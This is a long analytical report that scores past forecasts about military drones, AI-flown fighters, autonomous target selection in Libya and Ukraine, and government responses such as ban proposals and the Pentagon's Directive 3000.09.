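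The Flight Plan also contained claims that are easier to check. It listed ten assumptions, including that industry would deliver the technology in time and that the Air Force could afford the plan's benchmarks. Those are statements about what would happen, so it is fair to score the dates that rest on them as forecasts. Several of the claims also look like targets, since the planners called the document "an actionable plan" and made many of its first steps depend on funding.

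| Claim and date | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Machines able to complete the decision cycle in micro- or nanoseconds, 2047 | AI had flown fighters in mock combat, but nowhere near this speed | Not yet due |
| A modular medium-sized aircraft, 2020 | The Air Force dropped the MQ-X, and the Reaper had no successor in service | Wrong |
| A large aircraft for the missions of crewed heavy aircraft, 2020 | The Air Force never fielded one | Wrong |
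| One pilot controlling up to four aircraft, 2010 | It worked in limited use and tests, but each Reaper normally had its own crew | Partly right |
| Up to 40% fewer operators during transit, about 2010 | Crews were still flying each aircraft in transit in 2014, and this remained normal | Wrong |
| Swarms under one operator, 2025 to 2047 | Small drones had flown in swarms, but the Air Force did not use them routinely | Not yet due |
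| Loyal wingmen, in a first form by 2020 | The aircraft were entering production but not yet in service | Partly right |
| Cheap small drones as a possible next threat, no date | Armed groups and armies used them widely | Correct |

The three wrong forecasts all expected change too soon.

The forecast date for swarms is debatable because the planners called swarming a "near-term concept" but also put it in the final stage of their path to autonomy, between 2025 and 2047. The later date is fairer to use because it comes from the schedule. In 2014 they again called swarming a near-term concept, in almost the same words.

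### The aircraft planned for 2020

The medium aircraft was supposed to have one basic airframe that could carry different sensors and weapons. The planners hoped that its first version would shape the MQ-X, the expected successor to the Reaper. Later versions would add jobs such as evacuating the wounded, refuelling other aircraft and defending against missiles.

In 2012 Lieutenant General Larry James, the Air Force's intelligence chief, said the service did not "see a need to invest in MQ-X", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It would wait to see how the Navy's unmanned carrier aircraft turned out, which the Navy then made into a tanker. The Air Force also cut its planned Reaper purchases from 48 a year to 24. Armed Forces Journal's *Unloved aerial vehicles* contrasted these decisions with the promise to accelerate unmanned innovation, and noted that there had been no similar cuts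 to crewed aircraft.

Money was short. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014) records that the 2014 budget request cut research and procurement for unmanned aircraft by 33.4% from the year before. But the Air Force chose where to save, and it protected its new fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009) had already warned that the service's culture was perhaps the greatest obstacle and that no roadmap could fix it.

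By 2014, U.S. Air Force planners expected the next aircraft in about 2030, ten years later than the date expected five years earlier. In September 2026, the Air Force wanted 500 new drones to succeed the Reaper, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026).

The forecast for the large aircraft was less accurate. The Air Force expected to use one core airframe for surveillance first, and later for airlift, refuelling and bombing. No such aircraft followed, and the Air Force retired most of its Global Hawks, the closest equivalent it had.

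### Why each drone still needed a crew

The forecast of 40% fewer operators seems to come from a U.S. Air Force proposal for control stations at which one pilot and four sensor operators could manage four aircraft. Each Predator or Reaper needed a pilot and a sensor operator, so four aircraft needed eight people. The proposed stations would need five, or 37.5% fewer.

This was plausible because crews had already flown thousands of combat hours with several aircraft per pilot. But the planners limited it to "benign operations", such as flying to and from a patrol area. When a target appears or an engine fails, one of the four aircraft needs a pilot's full attention and somebody else has to take over the other three. The 2014 planners set stricter limits, writing that in the near term one crew could control several aircraft only if nobody was shooting, the airspace was safe and the targets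 could not move.

They also described crews still spending several hours controlling each aircraft in transit, and proposed a new workstation to fix this. GAO reported in the same year that the Air Force wanted about ten pilots for every patrol but often had fewer. A patrol keeps one drone over an area around the clock, so it needs several shifts a day, plus cover for leave and training. The Air Force expected the number of people flying, maintaining and supporting the large drones to grow from 2,100 in 2005 to 9,900 in 2017.

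Removing pilots would in any case have reduced staffing less than it seems. In 2009 the Air Force calculated that its planned fleet needed about 1,650 pilots, but 5,500 people to maintain the aircraft and 5,300 to process, analyse and pass on what the sensors collected. Pilots made up only about one in nine of the whole workforce. More drones also meant more video and more people to watch it, and software for flying the aircraft did nothing to reduce that work.

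A few years later Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the Air Force's work on drone capabilities, said that people physically flying Predators and Reapers "can't happen in the future", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He wanted one pilot to control a fleet of small drones, with a person still deciding on airstrikes. In December 2023 a single crew flew three Reapers at once in a demonstration. The forecast about one pilot and several aircraft was therefore partly right, but the demonstration was not enough to make the staffing forecast partly right, because that forecast required an actual saving.

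### The drone as a flying bomb

The planners' best forecast, only a few lines long, was that the next cheap threat might be a small drone, an "airborne IED" (improvised explosive device), and that other countries might use many small drones to overwhelm expensive weapons.

In October 2016 a booby-trapped Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters near Mosul, and the group was soon dropping grenades from shop-bought quadcopters. By 2025, according to many estimates, small drones were causing most casualties in Ukraine. In June of that year Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia on lorries and used them to damage bombers at several air bases.

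The planners had only called this possible, so their forecast was safer than the others. It was still specific and unusual for 2009, and the threat arrived within about seven years. The threat required very little progress in autonomy. Islamic State's drones were hobby aircraft with explosives attached, and a person with a screen or goggles steered most of those in Ukraine.

### Fighters flown by AI

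Computers learned to fly fighters in close combat well before 2047. In August 2020, a program from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in a simulator contest held by DARPA. The program was extremely good at aiming its gun while the two aircraft flew straight at each other, a manoeuvre that safety rules forbid in training. It also received exact information about where its opponent was, so it did not have to do what Boyd called observing.

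DARPA and the Air Force then tested AI programs on a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. The programs first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots sat on board but did not have to take over during the fights, and neither aircraft fired anything. In 2025 the Swedish company Saab let an AI program fly a Gripen fighter in mock combat at longer range, and the program signaled to the pilot when to fire.

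These tests suggest the 2009 planners were too cautious about machines' flying skill. They do not show that a machine can judge whether an aircraft is hostile, because everyone involved knew who the opponent was.

### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The planners imagined a "loyal wingman", an unmanned aircraft that would accompany a crewed one, scout, attack air defences, fight other aircraft and act as a "weapons 'mule'". This describes the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) well, which the Air Force began to buy in 2026. CCAs are jet drones, smaller than a normal fighter, that fly themselves while a person gives them tasks. General Atomics makes one CCA, the YFQ-42A, and Anduril makes another, the YFQ-44A.

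The Air Force cleared its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) for production in June 2026 (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). In September it planned to have at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick). By then Anduril's YFQ-44A had flown alongside F-35s, but the company was still working towards a full demonstration of crewed and uncrewed aircraft operating as a team (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). Anduril had also begun checking how air-to-ground weapons fit on the aircraft (Newdick, 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury Has Been Fit Checked With Air-To-Ground Munitions*).

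The YFQ-42A then fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert, Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. The target was digital, not a physical aircraft. An armed drone had already fired at a real fighter in December 2002, when a Predator shot at an Iraqi MiG-25 and the MiG shot the Predator down, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

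Air Force officials have said throughout that a person will authorise a CCA to fire. The pilot of a nearby fighter, or an operator elsewhere, supervises the flying and must approve any shot. This depends on a working radio link. If an enemy jams it, the aircraft must either hold its fire or decide for itself whether to shoot, which is a good reason to keep it close to a crewed fighter. The risk of jamming may also make the legal and ethical questions of 2009 harder to postpone once the Air Force has hundreds of these aircraft.

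The 2014 planners allowed 15 to 20 years for wingmen to work fully with crewed aircraft, which means 2029 to 2034. That looks much more realistic than 2020.

### Three cautious views

P. W. Singer, then at the Brookings Institution, already doubted that "in the loop" meant much when the Flight Plan came out. In *Wired for War* (2009), he argued that people's control over weapons was shrinking to a veto they were often reluctant to use. One of his examples was the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Its operators had only seconds to decide whether the computer was wrong.

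Singer's forecast is partly right. People still approve individual airstrikes, and that rule also applies to the CCA. But approval can become cursory. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza often spent about twenty seconds on each person a program called Lavender had marked as a target, though Israel's military disputed the magazine's account of the system. An officer who does this is formally in the loop, but Singer's point was that being in the loop may give a person little control.

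The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned instead in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the armed forces used too little autonomy. It found that they were neglecting proven functions such as automatic landing, partly because operators did not trust the machines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) explained that the board used "autonomy" to mean automating a particular function within programmed limits, which is closer to automation as defined earlier.

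The board also called "levels of autonomy" counter-productive, because they focus on the computer instead of on how it shares the work with a person, and because they suggest that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. The CCA supports this criticism, since no single level describes an aircraft that flies itself but needs permission to shoot. The board's advice to separate the autonomy software from the vehicle also held up well, as the Air Force awarded separate contracts for the CCA's mission software (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). However, the board's report is too vague to score as a forecast, because it mostly describes problems and recommends solutions.

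David Mindell, an engineer and historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought full autonomy was the wrong goal. In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), he drew on decades of work with undersea robots, and on spacecraft and drones. He argued that engineers often set out to build a machine that could work alone, then added ways for people to guide it because people wanted to change the plan when they learned something new. He expected the most advanced machines to keep working closely with people.

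The claim that full autonomy is the wrong goal is a value judgement, so outcomes can't prove or disprove it. The prediction that people would stay closely involved was correct for American combat aircraft up to December 2026. It was an easier forecast than the Air Force's, since it only required an existing arrangement to continue for eleven years. But the planners of 2009 could have made it too, and it would have given them a better idea of how many pilots to train.

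## Forecasts of when weapons would choose their own targets

Between 2007 and 2015, a British roboticist, a human rights group, the UK's defence ministry and a large group of AI researchers published views on how soon weapons would choose their own targets. Their estimates ranged from a few years to half a century, and some doubted it would ever happen. They disagreed partly about the technology, but much more about which weapons counted as choosing their own targets. Under the broadest definition, such weapons had been in service for decades.

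### What the forecasters wrote

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Sheffield, was among the first to warn about autonomous weapons. In *Automated Killers and the Computing Profession* (2007), he called the US military's plans for unmanned vehicles that could strike from the air, on land and under the sea "massive and realistic", but he gave no date for when they would decide whom to kill. In *The Grim Reality of Robots at War* (2008), he added that there would be "little warning" and that deployment was "likely to happen piecemeal". He came closest to a date in *Cassandra or False Prophet of Doom* (2008), where he wrote that the military might let unmanned systems make lethal decisions in the "near- to mid-term future". The words "might" and "mid-term" make this forecast too vague to score.

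In August 2009 Sharkey told experts in London that a robot able to tell friend from foe was at least 50 years away, according to TechRadar's *Robotics Prof issues warning on military bots*. Scientific American reported his doubts alongside the observation that computers could not even pick a cow out of a barnyard scene. But he thought armies would deploy the weapons long before they worked properly. He imagined a child pointing her ice cream at a robot to share it, and the robot shooting her.

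John Pike, who ran the defence website GlobalSecurity.org, predicted in the Washington Post in January 2009 that the US Army would field armed robots with superhuman intellects within a decade. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor, replied the same day on the law blog Opinio Juris. His post, *John Pike on "Stone-Cold Robot Killers on the Battlefield"* (2009), called this timetable "simply not imaginable". Anderson thought autonomous sniper robots were more than ten years away, if they ever came, and that robots would first take over jobs such as carrying supplies. Pike was wrong, since the Army had no such robots in January 2019 and still had none in December 2026.

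The British Ministry of Defence gave more reasoning for its forecast in *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011). It explained that a lawful attack requires someone to distinguish civilians from fighters and to weigh the likely civilian losses against the military gain. The ministry thought a machine would probably need artificial intelligence to do this. It reported a consensus that AI would arrive in "more than 5 years and less than 15 years", which means between March 2016 and March 2026. Until then, it expected people to keep intervening at key stages of any mission that involved weapons, apart from some niche tasks.

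A later chapter was more cautious, calling a machine that could think like a human "unlikely before the next 2 epochs". An epoch is a five-year period, and the first ran from 2011 to 2015. If that epoch counts as one of the two, both statements can be true only if AI arrived between 2021 and early 2026. Whether it did depends on what counts as thinking like a human, so the forecast about AI itself is too vague to score.

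In November 2012 the Human Rights Watch report *Losing Humanity* called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It cited predictions by military and robotics experts that such weapons could be developed within 20 to 30 years. One day later, Human Rights Watch used the phrase "matter of years not decades". People usually quote the longer estimate, and it is the one scored here.

British ministers were more sceptical. Lord Astor, a defence minister, told the House of Lords in March 2013 that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were not likely to "for many years, if at all", according to Hansard's *Armed Forces* (2013), the official record. Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, repeated the phrase in the Commons that June, according to HuffPost UK's *Britain Not Building 'Killer Robots', Minister Insists*.

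AI researchers then published the boldest of the well-known forecasts. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which opened for signature at an AI conference that July, predicted that deploying autonomous weapons would be feasible, "practically if not legally", within "years, not decades". Because the forecast was about feasibility, a government's decision not to build the weapons would not prove it wrong. The copy that Stop Killer Robots (2015) circulated gives the example of an armed quadcopter that can search for and kill people who meet pre-defined criteria. It excludes cruise missiles, and drones for which people make all the targeting decisions.

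### Three meanings of choosing a target

A weapon that "selects its own targets" could be doing any of three quite different things:

- **Signal homing:** the weapon attacks whatever gives off a certain kind of signal, such as a radar beam or the noise of a submarine.
- **Target following:** a person picks out one particular tank on a screen, and the weapon steers itself into that tank.
- **Open search:** a person gives the weapon an area and a description, and the weapon looks for people or vehicles that fit and attacks one of them.

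Target following is similar to a phone camera keeping a face in focus after the user taps on it. Open search is more like a security camera that picks out strangers by itself, except that the weapon also attacks the targets it picks out.

Signal homing and open search both meet the definition of an autonomous weapon used so far in this report, because nobody chooses the individual target. Target following does not meet it. News reports about "AI drones" often don't make this distinction, so they make a drone that can only follow the truck its pilot selected sound like one that finds its own targets.

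Some weapons fall between target following and open search. In April 2003 an American bomber attacked an Iraqi armoured column with bombs that each released 40 small warheads, which searched for the heat of vehicles below. Nobody assigned each warhead a tank, but people had already found the column, and the warheads searched a small patch of ground for a few seconds. I count this as closer to target following, because users know less about what a weapon will hit when it has to find more for itself and searches for longer.

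### Signal homing before 2007

Navies were the first to use signal homing. In 1943 both Germany and the United States began using torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a ship or submarine. Wilson's *Retro Robots on the Battlefield* describes the Mark 48 torpedo, which the US Navy has used since 1972. It can find a submarine by its noise or by sending out sonar pulses, and it can turn round and try again if it misses. A submariner reportedly said that the only questions in using one were whether the target was in range and whether you wanted to kill it.

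The CAPTOR mine, in common use by 1979, needed even less human input. It stayed in deep water for months, classified passing submarines by their sound and released a torpedo when it detected an enemy submarine. At about the same time, the US Navy began installing Phalanx, a gun that finds incoming missiles by radar, fires at them and stops when it detects that it has destroyed them.

Phalanx works this way because people react too slowly. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres per second, and the gun can hit it only within roughly the last 1,500 metres, which leaves about five seconds. The Ministry of Defence gave the same justification for C-RAM, a land-based system then used in Afghanistan to defend against rockets and mortar shells.

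The clearest example of an attacking weapon is Harpy, an Israeli drone developed in the 1980s. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles for hours until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar without anyone approving the attack. Sharkey himself cited Harpy in 2009 as a fully autonomous weapon already in use.

Machines can easily recognise an air-defence radar's signal, and few civilians own anything that emits a similar one. But Harpy cannot detect whether the radar is in an empty field or on a hospital roof. The person who launches the drone has to judge that beforehand, and the judgement can become outdated while the drone circles.

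The US Air Force had tried to go further with LOCAAS, a planned small cruise missile that would search an area for vehicles. *Killer robots*, a 2007 article by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, describes how it would cover 33 square miles with a laser sensor, identify targets and choose between three warhead settings. The idea was well established before the forecasts, but the Air Force never put the missile into service.

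### Target following in Ukraine

Missiles could follow a chosen target long before 2007. The Javelin, which American soldiers have carried since 1996, stores the heat image of the tank that the gunner selected and flies to the tank while the gunner takes cover. In Ukraine, this ability became cheap enough to put on drones that cost a few hundred dollars.

With automatic guidance, an attack by a small quadcopter goes roughly as follows:

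1. The pilot flies to the area and finds a target on the video.
2. The pilot marks the target with a box on the screen.
3. A small computer on the drone stores what is inside the box and looks for the same pattern in each new frame.
4. The computer steers to keep the pattern in the centre of the picture until the drone hits it, even if the radio link fails.

This usually covers the last few hundred metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels 300 metres in about eleven seconds, so the software is in control only briefly. It can still make mistakes, such as losing a vehicle that drives behind trees or tracking a patch of shadow beside the vehicle instead.

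In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, estimated that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. A unit would then need one or two drones to destroy a target instead of eight or nine. Such figures often come from the equipment's makers and users, so the true gain may well be smaller, but the guidance would still be worth buying unless the gain were much smaller.

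Even so, only a small share of drones had it at first. Bondar reported that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million drones it produced that year. The AI-enhanced drones missed less often, so their share of hits would have been higher. If they hit 75 percent of the time and the other drones 15 percent, that share would have been about 2.5 percent.

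Use then grew quickly. In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, so Auterion could have equipped about 0.7 percent of them, and several Ukrainian companies were selling similar kits. In January 2026 President Zelensky said drones had made about 820,000 video-confirmed hits during 2025. That total does not separate hits by drones that people steered all the way from hits by drones that finished the attack by themselves.

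Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 does not fit neatly into one category. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes. People had chosen the air bases and the types of bomber in advance, but it is unclear how much the software contributed to the choice of individual aircraft. This is more than ordinary target following, but much less than sending a drone to search a district for anything military.

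### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous evidence for open search comes from Libya. In March 2021 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, and their supply convoys, as they retreated from around Tripoli a year earlier.

The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that carries a small explosive charge and crashes into its target. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to their operators, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Newspapers soon reported that a robot might have killed people on its own for the first time.

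There are three separate claims here, and the evidence for them is not equally good:

- **The drone was in Libya.** This is well supported, because the panel published a photograph of a wrecked one.
- **It attacked without an operator choosing the target.** The panel described how the weapons were programmed, but did not set out evidence that a particular drone had worked this way in a particular attack.
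- **It killed someone while doing so.** The panel did not say this at all.

The head of STM, which makes the drone, said in June 2021 that it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had a commercial reason to say this, but also to make the drone sound clever in its earlier advertising. If a Kargu-2 lost its link just after an operator had marked a truck, it would only have needed to follow the truck, not select it. The evidence from Libya is therefore too weak to settle any of the forecasts.

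### Better evidence for open search

More convincing reports came later from Ukraine. In October 2023 New Scientist reported that the Ukrainian company Saker had developed a drone that could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and attack them without an operator. Saker said the military had already used this mode on a small scale. The claim came from the manufacturer, but many manufacturers would have avoided admitting such use.

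In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The service had found a commercially available Nvidia computer in captured drones. The drone determined its location by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground. An enemy's intelligence service is not a neutral source, and the hardware does not prove that every attack used autonomous targeting. But a drone with its own map, camera and processor needs much less help from an operator than an ordinary quadcopter.

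The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian troops had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times to coordinate small groups of drones. One drone typically scouted while others dropped bombs, and the drones set the timing of their strikes among themselves. People still chose the target area and authorised the attack, so this was only partly open search.

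Later that month, Zelensky told the UN General Assembly that it was only a matter of time before drones attacked people "all by themselves". He knew more about drone warfare than almost any other politician, and he still described this as something to come. Open search had reached the battlefield by 2025, mostly against vehicles and other equipment, but it was far from normal. There are no reliable figures for its share of strikes, and the evidence that drones pick out individual people is much weaker than the evidence that they pick out vehicles.

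Open search is much harder than following a target, largely because even a low error rate produces many false targets when civilian vehicles far outnumber military ones. Suppose a drone flies over a town containing one enemy tank and 100 civilian vehicles. Its software recognises the tank 95 percent of the time and mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank 1 percent of the time. On average it will report 0.95 real tanks and one false one, so more than half of the targets it reports will be civilian.

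If the same drone flies over a stretch of the front with 20 tanks and two civilian vehicles, it will report on average 19 real tanks and 0.02 false ones, or about one mistake in 950 reports. The share of mistakes is lower because most civilians have left, even though the software is no more accurate than before.

In 2011, Britain's Ministry of Defence thought that a degree of autonomous operation was "probably achievable now" where targets were easy to distinguish and little else was around. It cited the country's Brimstone and ALARM missiles as useful experience. It expected cluttered cities and coasts to be much harder, and it was right that the surroundings matter as much as the software.

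The other difficulty is telling which side a tank belongs to. Russia and Ukraine both use versions of the T-72, and both reuse captured vehicles, so a weapon that recognises a T-72 perfectly may still attack its own army. The 50 years in Sharkey's forecast about telling friend from foe have not yet passed, but Microsoft's 2015 photo-sorting network showed that recognising objects was a much smaller obstacle than he suggested.

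### The same forecasts under three definitions

Signal homing was already in use when the forecasts were made, so forecasts that placed it in the future are marked "wrong" for being too slow. Javelin and similar missiles could already follow targets too, so the table instead dates target following from 2024, when cheap drones began using it in large numbers. Open search is dated from its first reasonably documented combat use, in 2023.

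| Forecast | Signal homing | Target following on cheap drones | Open search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey, 2008: deployment will come piecemeal (no date) | Wrong, too slow | Correct | Correct |
| Anderson, 2009: not within a decade | Wrong, too slow | Correct | Correct |
| Ministry of Defence, 2011: people needed at key stages until AI arrives, between 2016 and 2026 | Wrong, too slow | Correct | Partly right |
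| Human Rights Watch, 2012: could be developed within 20 to 30 years | Wrong, too slow | Correct | Correct |
| Lord Astor, 2013: not for many years, if at all | Wrong, too slow | Too vague to score | Too vague to score |
| Open letter, 2015: feasible within years, not decades | Wrong, too slow | Correct | Correct |

Changing the definition turns a column of failures into successes. The overall count uses the open-search verdicts because they come closest to what the forecasters were arguing about. The open letter's quadcopter is an example of open search, and Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) stated that fully autonomous weapons did "not yet exist", which would make little sense if Harpy counted as one.

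Some of the forecasts judged correct took more skill than others. The letter's signatories set the shortest deadline, and the weapons appeared eight years later. But they forecast only that the weapons would be feasible, which is an easier claim to get right because it can be true even if nobody uses them. Human Rights Watch's experts allowed until at least 2032, so their forecast counts as correct even though the date was much too late to be a useful guide. They would have been wrong if they had written that the weapons would take at least 20 years.

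Sharkey's claim that deployment would be piecemeal best describes what happened. No army announced that its weapons would select their own targets. Engineers added automatic steering for the final seconds, then navigation without satellites, then software that suggests targets, and each step looked like a modest improvement on the one before. Sharkey was also largely right about "little warning", because the public learned about the Libyan case a year later from a few lines in a UN report.

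The British forecast is rated "partly right" because drones began to select targets within the period it covered, but without the kind of AI it had assumed armies would wait for, which could judge whether an attack was proportionate. The drones described above recognise shapes, and any legal judgement is made beforehand, if at all.

The same document made a more precise forecast, that automatic recognition of difficult objects, such as one person in a crowd or one vehicle in a queue of traffic, would become achievable within two epochs. This was correct. In 2018, for example, Chinese police used facial recognition to find a wanted man among about 60,000 people at a concert. The document also said that progress might come mostly from civilian products such as cameras, and the Nvidia computer in the V2U is some evidence for this.

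Lord Astor's forecast was hard to prove wrong, partly because "many years" sets no date and partly because of how the Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system. Under its definition, such a system must be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and match a human's grasp of the situation. Harpy and the V2U are only automated by that standard, so a minister could have repeated Astor's answer in 2026. The ministry itself applied the definition inconsistently, classing C-RAM as automated in one paragraph and calling it an autonomous weapon system sixteen paragraphs later.

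### Why jamming drove adoption

Most forecasters expected armies to want autonomy because it would save money and personnel, or because machines would react faster. Sharkey, for example, listed low cost, fewer personnel and better performance in complex missions. In Ukraine, armies wanted autonomy mainly because radio links kept failing.

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone can't pick out its pilot's commands or the pilot loses the video. Jamming is strongest close to the jammer, and armies put jammers on or near the things they most want to protect, so a drone tends to lose its link in the last few hundred metres, just when the pilot most needs it. Flying low makes this worse because hills and buildings can block the signal even without jamming. In May 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about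 10,000 drones a month, many of them to electronic warfare.

Even crude automatic guidance can lower the cost of each hit. If a drone costs $500 and 15 percent of drones hit, each hit costs about $3,300. If a $100 guidance computer raises the hit rate to 75 percent, the cost per hit falls to $800. The computer would still be worth buying if it cost as much as the drone and raised the hit rate only to 40 percent, because each hit would then cost $2,500. The computer only has to guide the drone better than a pilot looking at a blank screen could, so it need not make better decisions than people usually do.

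Drones can also avoid jamming without autonomy. In 2024 Russian units began to fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre many kilometres long, which carries video and commands that radio jammers cannot affect. Ukraine copied them. These drones are slower and their cables can snag, but a person stays in control until impact. Jamming created demand for ways to finish an attack without radio, and the two main ones were fibre and automatic guidance. If fibre had been cheaper and lighter, target following might have spread more slowly.

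Of the forecasters scored here, the British Ministry of Defence came closest to seeing this. It wrote that autonomy "provides back-up options should control data links be disrupted", and warned elsewhere that an enemy would attack those links electronically. It also noted that a drone that analysed its own pictures would have less need to transmit in dangerous places. But it listed back-up options only after two other reasons for autonomy, more effective systems and savings in manpower, and did not realise how important they would become.

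They also expected the law to have the opposite effect. They reasoned that somebody must remain legally responsible for an attack, so any armed system on a long and complex mission would have to keep a two-way, though not necessarily continuous, link to the people in charge. If a drone lost contact, it would circle while it tried to reconnect, or fly home. That makes sense for a Reaper, which costs millions of dollars and can stay up all day. But a small attack drone's battery lasts perhaps twenty minutes, and the drone often can't land safely with its explosive on board, so its users would rather have it continue the mission.

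## Forecasts of how governments would respond to autonomous weapons

The British Ministry of Defence expected existing law to keep people in contact with its armed drones. Campaigners predicted an arms race unless governments agreed on an early ban on autonomous weapons. Two American law professors thought a ban would fail and hoped armies' own rules would work instead. A roboticist argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, in which case a ban could lead to more deaths.

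### The argument for an early ban

Part of Human Rights Watch's case in 2012 was that governments give up a weapon more easily before they have paid for it and come to rely on it.

The AI researchers who signed the 2015 open letter hosted by the Future of Life Institute wrote that if there were no ban and any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Autonomous weapons need no expensive or scarce materials, unlike nuclear weapons, which need uranium or plutonium. The signatories therefore expected every significant military power to mass-produce them cheaply. They called these weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and thought it only a matter of time before terrorists, warlords and dictators had them too.

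Communications of the ACM (2015) reported that Toby Walsh, an AI professor who helped to organise the letter, hoped it would "help move the UN talks along". Stop Killer Robots relayed an early count of 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 AI and robotics researchers. These researchers knew a lot about AI, but the forecast was mostly about how governments behave.

### The argument that a ban would fail

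Anderson and Waxman (2012), in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, had argued the opposite seven months before Human Rights Watch published its report. Kenneth Anderson was the law professor who had dismissed John Pike's ten-year timetable, and Matthew Waxman taught law at Columbia University. They thought autonomous weapons were inevitable but would arrive "one small step at a time". Their example was a small armed robot that protects peacekeepers from snipers:

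1. The robot looks for enemy weapons and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to fire.
2. A later version starts the attack by itself, and the soldier can only veto it.
3. The enemy jams or hacks the radio link, so engineers cut the link and let the robot follow its own programming.

Each step solves a practical problem, so autonomy arrives gradually, as Sharkey had also expected. The third step was a very good forecast of what happened in Ukraine. Anderson and Waxman understood the effect of jamming better than the British ministry did. They criticised its plan for a two-way link because the link might be one of the easiest parts of the system to attack.

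They concluded that treaty negotiators would be unable to agree on which weapons to prohibit, because there would be no obvious boundary between those weapons and permitted ones. The chemical weapons treaty avoids this problem because everyone knows what the forbidden product is. They also concluded that countries that did not expect to fight would happily support a ban, while those that did would stay out or cheat. They added that a ban might rule out weapons that would eventually harm fewer civilians.

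The history of earlier weapons bans only partly supports these forecasts. The Church's 1139 ban on crossbows between Christians and governments' 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons had little lasting effect. But the ban on poison gas and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers have mostly held. Anderson and Waxman attributed the laser ban largely to military officers who disliked the weapon. This suggests that a weapon is easiest to ban when armies do not much want it.

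They wanted the United States to write rules for its own weapons, explain them publicly and persuade other countries to adopt similar ones, rather than seek a treaty. This was mainly advice. But they also predicted that norms (shared expectations about acceptable conduct) would develop gradually along with the weapons, and that prediction can be scored.

### The argument that robots could behave better than soldiers

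Between 2007 and 2009, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that robots could behave better in war than people do. He reasoned that a robot feels no fear or desire for revenge, and that it can hold its fire when a soldier would shoot in self-defence, because losing a robot matters less than losing a person. As evidence of how badly people behave, he cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted to mistreating them.

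He proposed an "ethical governor", named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. After the robot decides to attack but before it fires, this software checks whether the mission requires the attack and whether any rule forbids it, for example because the target is in a cemetery. It then estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon or an angle of attack that would reduce it. If the harm is still excessive, the robot does not fire.

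The last check is the hardest. Anderson and Waxman described the basic calculation, which can be written with *H* for the expected civilian harm, *M* for the expected military advantage and *T* for the point at which harm becomes excessive. The robot must refuse to attack if:

*H* − *M* > *T*

A computer can do the subtraction, but *H* and *M* have no common unit. There is no accepted way to work out how many bystanders' lives a bridge is worth, and commanders who make this judgement today do not have to put a number on it. A governor also depends on what the robot can recognise. The robot can reliably spare a hospital marked on its map, but not one that doctors opened in a school last week.

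### The Pentagon's rules

On November 21, 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch called for a ban, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved, though people sometimes describe it as a ban. On the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Anderson called the directive's approach and that of Human Rights Watch "strongly incompatible, indeed opposite".

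The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each attack, and the phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Three senior officials must also approve any autonomous weapon outside certain exempt categories before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this review for "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

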